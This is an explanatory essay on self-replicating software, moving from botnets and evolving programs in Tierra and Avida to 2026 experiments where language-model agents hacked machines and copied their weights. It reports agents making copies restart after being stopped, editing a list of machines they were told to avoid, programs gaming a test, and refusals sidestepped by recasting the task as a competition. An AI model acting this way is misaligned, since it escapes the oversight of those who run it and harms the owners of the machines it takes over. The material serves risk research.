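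While Hajime occupied a device and kept Mirai out, Mirai's operators could not use that device to attack websites. This benefited outsiders, but the device's owner still had an intruder. Hajime's operator could also change what Hajime did at any time, so it would stay harmless only as long as the operator wanted. The operator sent out 50 updates between 18 March and 31 May 2018.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, permanently disabled poorly secured devices. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million, but that figure is unconfirmed. BrickerBot is the closest thing to a predator in this case, though it destroyed the host along with the malware on it. In the example above, it would shrink the pool of 300,000, because no strain can infect a disabled device. It may therefore have protected the websites that botnets attacked, but the devices' owners lost working cameras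 and routers.

BrickerBot did not wipe out Mirai, whose variants were still widespread in early 2018. Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues describe Mirai as still one of the dominant malware families in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, which uses data up to May 2020.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the takedowns of 2026

Nearly ten years after the release of Mirai's code, the pool of poorly secured devices still exists. In *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the security company Censys describes these devices as widely exploited. A US bill to set minimum security standards for devices the government buys stalled in 2017, and a later version became law only in 2020.

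By March 2026, the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad had together infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and home routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets* describes all four as derived from Mirai and reports that Kimwolf also used Android TV boxes. The botnets' operators sold other criminals access to the devices. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that Mirai sent against the journalist Brian Krebs's website in 2016.

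Kimwolf and JackSkid both infected devices that a firewall normally shields from the internet, so they probably competed for some of the same ones. The Justice Department's total of three million covers all four botnets, so it does not show how they divided the devices or how often one took them from another. A decade of rivalry did not keep the total low. It was five times Mirai's peak, although the comparison is rough because people own more connected devices than in 2016 and the authorities may have counted differently.

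On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to control the four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany took action against the operators. As with Conficker, cutting off the operators does not remove the malware from the devices. Unless someone secures the devices, another botnet can take them over, as B does in the example when defenders remove A.

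There is little evidence about how long the effect of the March operation lasted. In June, *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), from the Russian outlet CNews, reported that removing Aisuru and Kimwolf had not reduced the problem of DDoS attacks in Russia. Attackers could have switched to other botnets, so this does not show that the two had grown back. In July, the FBI and Google acted against another network, NetNut, and the Popa botnet, both linked to infections with Mirai variants, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). The March operation therefore removed four large competitors, but the business they were in continued.

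Botnets like Sality and Hajime, whose infected devices pass instructions directly to one another instead of through a central server, are harder to take down. Sality had been active since at least 2003 when authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in August 2026. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that they cut more than 15,000 computers off from its operators.

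Competition may have somewhat reduced the number of devices Mirai held, though nobody can observe how many it would have held without rivals. But the measurements show devices moving from one botnet operator to another, and the clearest reductions followed Deutsche Telekom's update and, probably, action by other network operators. An infected device may resist the next intruder, but its owner has already lost control of it. AI agents able to run on home computers could compete in the same way, and the owners would be no better off if one agent kept another out.

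## Tierra, Avida and later experiments with evolving programs

Conficker and Mirai changed only when people rewrote them. Programs can also change on their own if their copies sometimes contain errors and pass those errors on. Since around 1990, researchers have bred such programs in small simulated worlds where they can inspect every copy. This makes it easier than in the wild to distinguish the limits people imposed from those that arose among the programs.

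### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first of these worlds, Tierra, as a simulated computer running inside a real one. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gives two main reasons for the simulation. Programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to get rid of, and a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it, so Ray designed a more forgiving language. A run goes like this:

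1. Ray puts one program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for 60,000.
2. The program looks for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, works out its own length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time.
3. The copy gets its own simulated processor. Tierra gives each program a short turn, and all of them go on copying.
4. When the memory is about 80% full, a part of the system called the reaper starts to remove programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so the oldest usually go first, though programs that make mistakes move up sooner.
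5. Tierra changes a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely elsewhere in memory.

By the time the memory is full, with about 375 programs, some copies contain errors, and one kind of error produces parasites. The first program marks the start of its copying code with one pattern and its own end with another, and a single changed bit can turn the first pattern into the second. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long, so it leaves the copying code out of its offspring. The offspring can't copy themselves alone, but they can use a neighbour's copying code, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code.

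When Tierra's settings favour short programs, parasites multiply faster than their hosts as long as hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no host within reach and die, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Resistant hosts of 79 instructions then appeared and dominated some runs for long periods. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Another program, 80 instructions long, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying code, the program took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. This drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs closely resembled each other, and programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours evolved among them. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded these groups.

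Ray wrote none of these enemies, so Tierra shows that a population of replicators can produce its own. The memory stayed roughly 80% full for the rest of each run. Parasites changed which programs occupied the memory but had little effect on how much was occupied, much as rivalry between botnets moved devices from one operator to another.

Parasites stopped a few kinds of program from displacing the rest. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

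### Sturdy programs and evolving enemies in Avida

*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida as the most widely used software for research of this kind. As in Tierra, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited memory and processor time.

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues used Avida to test whether the fastest copier always wins. They let each of 40 ancestral programs evolve twice, once at a low rate of copying errors and once at a rate four times as high. In 12 of the 40 cases, the dominant program from the low error rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high rate. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete, raising the error rate step by step, and in all 12 cases the slower program won once errors were frequent enough.

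Errors did less harm, on average, to the slower programs. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest", according to Caltech. The name comes from picturing a fast, fragile program on a high, narrow peak and a slower, sturdier one on a lower, flatter hill, where a random step does not lead as far down.

Suppose each copy contains m errors on average, and any one error ruins the copy with probability h. The share of copies that still work is then about e^(−hm). Let a fast program copy itself 1.5 times as often as a sturdy one, with h = 0.8 for the fast program and 0.3 for the sturdy one. The two produce working copies at the same rate when

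1.5 × e^(−0.8m) = e^(−0.3m)

which gives m = ln 1.5 / 0.5, or about 0.8 errors per copy. With more errors than that the sturdy program wins. With no errors at all sturdiness is worth nothing, and the faster copier always wins.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, studied how parasites affect an evolving population. In their version of Avida, a program obtained resources by computing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions brought no extra reward. A parasite could infect a program if both computed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. They ran 50 populations without parasites and added parasites to 50 others.

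The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. A host could escape infection by switching functions, but parasites often kept the ability to attack four or five functions, including ones that hosts had already abandoned. The safest functions were therefore new ones, which were usually harder. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts lost much of this complexity.

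The parasites also made hosts better at escaping. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites as in populations that had not. The researchers also replayed parasites recorded in earlier runs, which could not respond to the hosts. Hosts wiped out these parasites in 30 populations, including 12 whose parasites had also died out in the original run. An enemy that does not adapt may therefore stop limiting a replicator that does, which is a problem for the strong version of the claim.

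People who remove replicators can face the same difficulty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying still sped up, because the test always supplied the same inputs and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, and programs evolved that did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed by luck. The programs evolved these behaviors without understanding that they were being tested, because the deletions spared mutants that copied faster only outside the test.

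### Which limits arose by themselves

The experimenters limited population size in Tierra and Avida. Ray chose the size of Tierra's memory and how full it could get before the "reaper" began deleting programs. In the Avida experiment with parasites, a host population without parasites could reach 14,400 programs. No program in either system could add memory or get a faster processor.

Programs evolved to use memory and processor time more efficiently. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that when the settings favoured short programs, the first program's descendants shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The 22-instruction programs copied themselves in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the first program. The same amount of memory could hold about 3.6 times as many of them, so carrying capacity, counted in programs, rose. In one long run, a program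 also evolved a way to double its share of processor time, but this left less for other programs.

The other limit in Tierra was copying error, which, unlike the parasites, could wipe out a whole community. Two communities died after their programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. At Tierra's usual error rates, a copy of 1,000 instructions contains between 0.4 and one error on average, so a large share of copies are faulty. Near the end of one community, only a few programs could still copy themselves, and their offspring could not. Ray suggests that the programs had become too long to copy accurately and had "melted".

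Growth in these worlds stopped when resources ran short, because the experimenters had fixed the supply. Enemies redistributed that supply among the programs. Copying errors were the only limit that came from the programs themselves and wiped them out.

### Copiers from random code

Ray started Tierra with a working program, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with a memory of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In each round they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, which could rewrite either half, and then separated the halves. The researchers never added or removed strings and did not reward any behavior.

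Stable self-copying programs appeared in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. A copier spreads by writing itself over whatever string it meets, so the population cannot grow. The random strings had no defences, so the copiers' spread doesn't show how well they would do against established rivals. No copiers appeared in one very simple programming language, where the shortest copier a person can write is much longer than in the other languages.

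A later experiment with a similar setup gave each program a mathematical problem and let those that solved it interact more often. According to *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), copying and problem-solving evolved together from random code over a million rounds. Programs that could copy themselves still overwrote programs that solved their problem but could not copy themselves.

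### Language models as a source of mutations

Most random changes to a program are useless. A language model is trained on a lot of working code, so the changes it proposes are more likely to run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and a warrior wins by crashing the others and being the last one running. Ray had listed Core War programs among those that can copy themselves but not evolve.

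The researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors, and kept the best of each kind. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. After 1,000 rounds of changes and selection against each human warrior separately, the evolved warriors together beat 89% of the 294. But each evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% on average, because it had adapted to one opponent.

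Kumar and colleagues then ran an arms race, in which each new warrior had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the warriors got better at beating human-written programs they had never faced, and one beat 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. This trend in behavior was weak and showed up only across many runs. If it holds elsewhere, defenders would do better to look for how a replicator behaves than for particular pieces of code.

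Warriors that started many parallel processes tended to do best, because an opponent had to stop every one of them. A defender trying to remove a self-copying agent would likewise have to stop every copy. But the warriors could not leave an 8,000-cell memory, and people ran each round of selection. Core War therefore tests how quickly a language model can improve a replicator, not how far one could spread.

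### Agents that reproduced without being told to

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares where energy sources grew back. An agent used one unit of energy per step to stand still, two to move and 150 to reproduce, and it died when it ran out. The instructions described the world and the available actions but did not set a goal.

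Agents running on GPT-4o-mini chose to reproduce when energy was plentiful and they had no option to attack or share. Their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Most reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, while some built up a larger reserve first.

The authors suggest that agents may have an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but this setup is weak evidence for that. "Reproduce" was one of only a few available actions, and models are trained on many descriptions of simulations in which the goal is to reproduce. Reproduction was also easy, because the simulation created the new agent as soon as the parent gave up the required resources. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that agents can grow in number without developers giving them the goal of multiplying, if copying is an available action and resources are plentiful.

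The researchers' budget limited the experiment before energy did. Every decision an agent made required a paid request to a model provider, and as the population grew, the requests became so expensive that the researchers tested reproduction on only this model. In later runs, which allowed attacks and sharing, they capped the population at 60.

Behaviour under scarcity depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. With two agents and no energy source, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials. Whether agents fight over scarce resources, and so limit each other's numbers, may therefore depend on developers' choices.

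### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment the underlying model never changed. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether language models themselves could evolve. Evolution requires reproduction, differences that offspring inherit, and an effect of those differences on how many offspring survive to reproduce. Hintze compared five ways of reproducing and tested three of them:

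| How the model reproduces | What its offspring inherit | Source of differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights file | All the weights, exactly | None | Copies itself but cannot evolve |
| Writes a text from which a new model is trained | The text | Errors in writing it out | Very small models evolve |
| Copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Populations die out, stop changing or improve slightly |
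| Teaches a new model | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Offspring know much less |
| Copies its weights, then trains the copy further | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the collection | Not tested |

In Hintze's system, the genome is the text of a short program, 1,791 bytes long in the first version. Running the program builds a new language model and trains it on that text. The system then prompts the new model, which writes the text out again, and the cycle repeats. The model picks each character partly at random, so the text sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations.

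Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest failed, because nearly any change breaks a program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores. A model with a harmless error in a comment passed it to all 20 of its offspring, so the differences are inherited.

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor one. Each model had a computing budget B per generation. It spent C on its own training and R on each offspring, so a working model could have

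(B − C)/R

offspring, rounded down. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, in trillions of arithmetic operations, the first model had 24 offspring, but only about 5.5% of its copies were exact. In the early generations as few as 7 of the 100 models worked. By the sixteenth, 92% of copies were exact, and two mutations accounted for the improvement.

In an earlier population, Hintze chose as parents the models that reproduced with the least training, without checking that their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

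Selection also preserved only the information it acted on. One lineage carried a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and Hintze kept the offspring that played best. The lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on a single graphics processor. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of them.

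In this version, each model's program copied its weights and altered a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Working models started with a score of 50% on the block-catching game and reached only 57% to 60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the broken models.

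Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working model had come to write the same two extra characters in the line of code that altered the weights, a change that arose independently in each population. The characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program skipped the alteration and made exact copies.

Exact copying spreads because it avoids harmful mutations. Suppose mutation ruins one offspring in ten. A model that copies itself exactly then leaves 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many working offspring as its rivals. Starting from 1% of the population, exact copiers become the majority in about 44 generations. A useful mutation could later give the mutating models an advantage, but they may have died out by then. Living things also face pressure towards fewer mutations, but each further gain in accuracy takes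 more resources, and their mutation rate never reaches zero, as software's can. When Hintze tried to stop exact copying from spreading by giving exact copies no offspring, all 80 populations died out.

Larger models hold far more knowledge than a short text can, so Hintze had one of the smallest available, Qwen3-0.6B, train its successor on text it had generated. After training on about two billion tokens (pieces of words), the successor could reproduce the genome text well, but on tests of knowledge and ability its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Training took two days on a rented professional graphics processor or three on a consumer one. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-taught successors would take about four and a half years on the consumer card.

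Models small enough to copy by teaching also cannot write the first genome. Hintze asked nine leading models for one, and five produced a text that worked for at least two generations. Two open-weight models also succeeded, but the smaller has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze is more concerned about tiny models, which can already evolve to do one narrow task with few resources, and warns that someone could select them for the ability to exploit a security weakness.

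### Exact copies and deliberate changes

A capable AI agent that replicates today would most likely copy its weights exactly, since that requires by far the fewest resources of the methods Hintze describes. Its copies would therefore not evolve, which removes two limits that arose in Tierra. Copying errors could not turn some agents into parasites on the rest, and a copy of a copy would work as well as the original. Exact copying would also prevent selfish mutations like those that may eventually weaken the giant supercolonies of Argentine ants.

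Exact copying also has a drawback for the agents, because those with identical weights share the same weaknesses. A defence that works against one is likely to work against many, unless their instructions or circumstances make them behave differently. Rabbits, by contrast, became resistant to myxoma virus because some were born less vulnerable than others. Exact copies also keep whatever restraint developers trained into the original. In an evolving lineage, that restraint could decay like Hintze's 100 facts if it did not help reproduction, and disappear faster if it hindered reproduction.

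But an agent can change its successors on purpose, without waiting for errors, by rewriting their instructions or software or by training a copy of its weights further. Hintze calls further training "Lamarckian self-modification", after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Hintze did not test such training, and whether it would produce better replicators is unknown.

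Hintze's mutating populations needed variation to improve but lost most of their offspring to it. An agent that changed its copies deliberately would avoid this trade-off. It could keep exact copies of a version that works, try changes on a few others, and copy only the ones that succeed. The Core War results suggest that even a small language model can propose useful changes when something tests the results.

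Once successors differ, selection acts on them again, and versions that copy themselves more will outnumber the rest, whether or not anyone intended it. Parasites could also return, because an agent or a person could write one that uses other agents' machines or accounts.

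## AI agents that copied their own weights in laboratory networks

Language models that can do useful work are much larger than the ones Hintze bred, and each copy needs a machine with enough memory to run it. In 2026, three groups of researchers, at Palisade Research, the University of Toronto and Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could take over other machines and start copies there. Each group used machines it had set up for the test.

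### Tests before 2026

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. A forum review, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gives their success rates as 50% and 90% of trials. According to the review, the models did copy themselves and adapt when they ran into errors, but they fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

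In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues broke self-replication into parts with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a company's control, setting up a copy on another machine, and staying there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. The best RepliBench result cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

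But an agent that can do each part separately may still fail to do them all in sequence. In a later experiment by Pan's team, a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine. Neither line of work tested whether an agent could take over a machine, copy itself there and leave a copy that could do the same.

### From one machine to the next

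Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told an agent on one machine to take over a second machine and install a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
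|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
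| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so their results show how well a more capable model could carry out the replication, not that those models can escape. The open-weight Qwen models did copy themselves, except for Qwen3.5-35B, which never succeeded. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded at the same size, so a newer model can replicate better without needing a bigger machine.

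The researchers then used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack a second target, and copies from there to attack a third. The success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6%. The copies took control of the later targets 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 64% for the original, and most of their failures came after that. An agent in control of a machine had to start a second agent to do the copying, and more attempts failed at this step than at any other. Others failed while transferring the weights or starting the model. The weights were identical in every generation, but each agent had installed them in its own way, and the next one had to work with that setup. The targets also differed, and the first rate is based on only nine successes, so the fall is weak evidence that the copies got worse with each generation.

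Refusals made a larger difference. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. If refusals count as failures, the three success rates are 7%, 9% and 1%. Refusals come from the model's training, so no rabbit or worm has a limit like this. They are also easy to remove. Air and colleagues often avoided them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test, and anyone with an open-weight model can train them out.

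In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the second machine and passed on the instruction, and the copies continued to the third and fourth without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and ended because the researchers stopped it. This shows that the process can work, but one chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would. In another test, agents had to start the next copy themselves, and only 3 of 48 attempts produced a working copy.

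All these agents copied themselves because someone told them to. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though the success rate it measured on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. It is therefore unsettled whether an agent would start copying itself without being told to. That question matters less when someone releases an agent on purpose, since that person can tell it to copy itself.

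### How long a copy has to last

In Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition, κq > μ, a population grows if it gains more copies per attempt than it loses. Each success here adds one copy, so κ = 1, and Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the first target gives q = 0.19. The population therefore grows only if fewer than 19% of copies disappear during one attempt, so an average copy must last more than about 5.3 attempts. At the third target's success rate of 6%, it must last about 16.

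Air and colleagues put the time per replication at 30 to 60 minutes. If an attempt takes an hour, a copy must survive five to 16 hours to produce one new copy on average. Companies usually take much longer to notice an intruder. The median is 10 days, according to the security company Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite. A copy that lasted 10 days could make 240 attempts and, at a 6% success rate, leave about 15 new copies.

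This calculation assumes an endless supply of machines as easy to take over as Palisade's. Each of those had one planted weakness and none of the defences companies normally add. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look much less alarming under ordinary monitoring. The agents also knew their target's address in advance. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

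Suppose only one in every hundred machines that an agent tries is both vulnerable and able to run the model. The success rate falls from 19% to 0.19%, and an average copy has to last about 526 attempts to replace itself. At an hour each, that is 22 days, so copies that lasted only 10 days would die out. In practice, an agent could rule out most unsuitable machines in much less than an hour, so its copies would not need to last as long. But a population can still fail to grow long before it fills its available hosts, because hosts are hard to find.

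### A week on 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more targets and more time in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a network of 33 simulated machines, including office servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and started one agent on an additional machine in the same network. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

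On average, the agents took control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Only 44% of individual attempts gave an agent control of its target, but other copies could try the same machine again later.

If the population grew from one agent to 21.4, counting the original, the average doubling time over the 168 hours was

168 / log₂(21.4) ≈ 38 hours

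This average is misleading because the population did not grow exponentially. The agents had reached about half the network, or 16 or 17 machines, after five days, and added only about four more in the last two days. With a 38-hour doubling time, there would have been about nine agents after five days, and the number would have more than doubled in the last two. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as linear at first and then slowing, as the agents ran short of machines and the remaining ones proved difficult. The 38-hour figure is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how many copies there would be after a month.

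Growth was linear at first, although more copies should produce new ones faster. The most likely explanation is that the copies shared a fixed supply of computing power. The researchers did not have enough GPUs to put real ones in every network, so the agents sent their requests to a common pool of 30, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each run. The pool would therefore process requests from twenty agents little faster than requests from ten. This resource limit resembles the bandwidth shortage that slowed Slammer, but it came from the experimental setup. In a real outbreak, each machine with a GPU would add computing power, but the first agent might start with much less than the pool provided.

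Because of the shared pool, the agents in these runs also copied only their programs, not their weights. Guan and colleagues tested weight copying separately, on the five machines meant to have GPUs. The agent had full control of each machine from the start. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), it installed a working model and launched a copy of itself that used that model. When the copy could use a model running elsewhere, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded.

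In these experiments, every machine had at least one planted weakness and could contact every other machine. No one defended the machines, and none ran security software or contained rival malware, so the experiments did not test the strong version of the claim.

One run gives some idea of what happens when defenders remove most of the copies, although the researchers excluded it from their results because their own mistake had made it far too easy for the agents to spread. After 80 hours they tried to stop every agent by hand, but they missed one, and it spread through the network again. This population could therefore regrow from a single agent, whereas the Argentine ants may need large numbers to compete.

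Some agents also made themselves harder to remove. In two runs, an agent set up a copy to restart if someone stopped it, although it had not been told to do this. Others edited a list of machines that the researchers had told them to leave alone. The outer barriers held because the researchers had put them out of the agents' reach. An agent that can make itself harder to remove lowers its own loss rate, as the surviving rabbits in Australia did over several generations.

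### Finding room for the weights

A copy with its own weights needs a machine that can store and run them. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB and ran on two H100s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed one A100, an older model. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. In principle, that is enough for a large number of copies, but many of those GPUs share a server with others or sit in guarded data centres. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of servers that can be reached from the internet have a suitable GPU. An agent with money could also rent a machine.

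A copy without a GPU can send its requests to a copy that has one, as most of the copies in the Toronto design would. This lets a population spread to cameras and old office computers, but the number of copies that can act at once still depends on the available GPUs. Guan and colleagues argue that such a population has no single point of failure because requests can move to another GPU. In the main runs, however, every request passed back through the first machine, so those runs did not test this claim.

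The weights also have to be transferred to the new machine. At a gigabit per second, a good speed for an office network, 119 GB takes about 16 minutes. Over a home connection with a 20-megabit-per-second upload speed, it takes 13 hours. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead, which avoids the slow upload but makes the copy depend on that website.

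In the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that moving so much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect the transfers, along with unusual GPU use, but they point out that AI companies move large models every day and that the agents used different transfer methods and settings from one run to the next. The experts' objection is strong for an ordinary office, where few people have a reason to copy 119 GB, but weaker for organizations that own many GPUs, which are also where a large model could run.

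### Small models on cheap devices

A smaller model avoids much of this difficulty. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, which the same home connection could upload in under half an hour. Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether such models could spread across cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

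In the first test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar machine and succeeded on eight. The Chinese technology site 量子位, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports that these included Macs, a gaming graphics card and a small hobbyist computer. It also reports that when agents passed their notes on solving installation problems to the next generation, success rose from 45% to as much as 84%. The copies could therefore improve without any change to their weights by inheriting what earlier copies had learned.

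To test the whole process, the researchers used GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model. It had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the fifth.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that this was not self-replication because the model directing the work ran elsewhere. The critics are right that GLM-5.2 copied a different, smaller model. The tests also left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman are more cautious than some of the headlines. They write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small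 models to match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Even then, a small model would still have to succeed on machines with their normal security in place.

Speed is a harder limit. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which 量子位 says cost $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. If the model had to write 100,000 tokens to take over and set up another group of boxes, the writing alone would take about three days. This fits the doubling time of a few days that the researchers expected for such a replicator but did not measure.

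Kimwolf, a botnet that infected Android TV boxes, held more than two million devices at its peak. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would write about 52,000 tokens a second in total. 量子位 puts the total at 80,000 and equates it to 40 H100s, so even the higher figure is equivalent to only a few server racks. The 15 boxes shared a local network, and a group scattered across different homes would probably run more slowly.

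But a slow replicator can still become numerous. With a three-day doubling time, no losses and no shortage of boxes, one group would become 133,000 in about 17 doublings, or roughly seven weeks. Zhou and Freeman note that there would be no central point from which to shut the copies off. The weak hardware would limit the copies' reasoning far more than their number, but even simple malware can knock large websites offline when it runs on two million devices.

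### A pool of hosts that grows with skill

A single patch protected a machine from Code Red or Slammer, but an agent that can use many weaknesses is harder to shut out. If each of k weaknesses occurs independently on a share p of machines, the share with at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each weakness is present on 1% of machines, a worm that can use only one weakness can infect 1% of machines, and patching that weakness everywhere reduces this to zero. An agent that can use 20 weaknesses can infect about 18% of machines if the weaknesses occur independently, and patching one of them everywhere reduces this only to about 17%. If the weaknesses tend to occur together on badly maintained machines, the agent can infect a smaller share, but patching one weakness still does not reduce that share to zero. The agent also spreads faster when more machines are vulnerable, because each search is more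 likely to find one.

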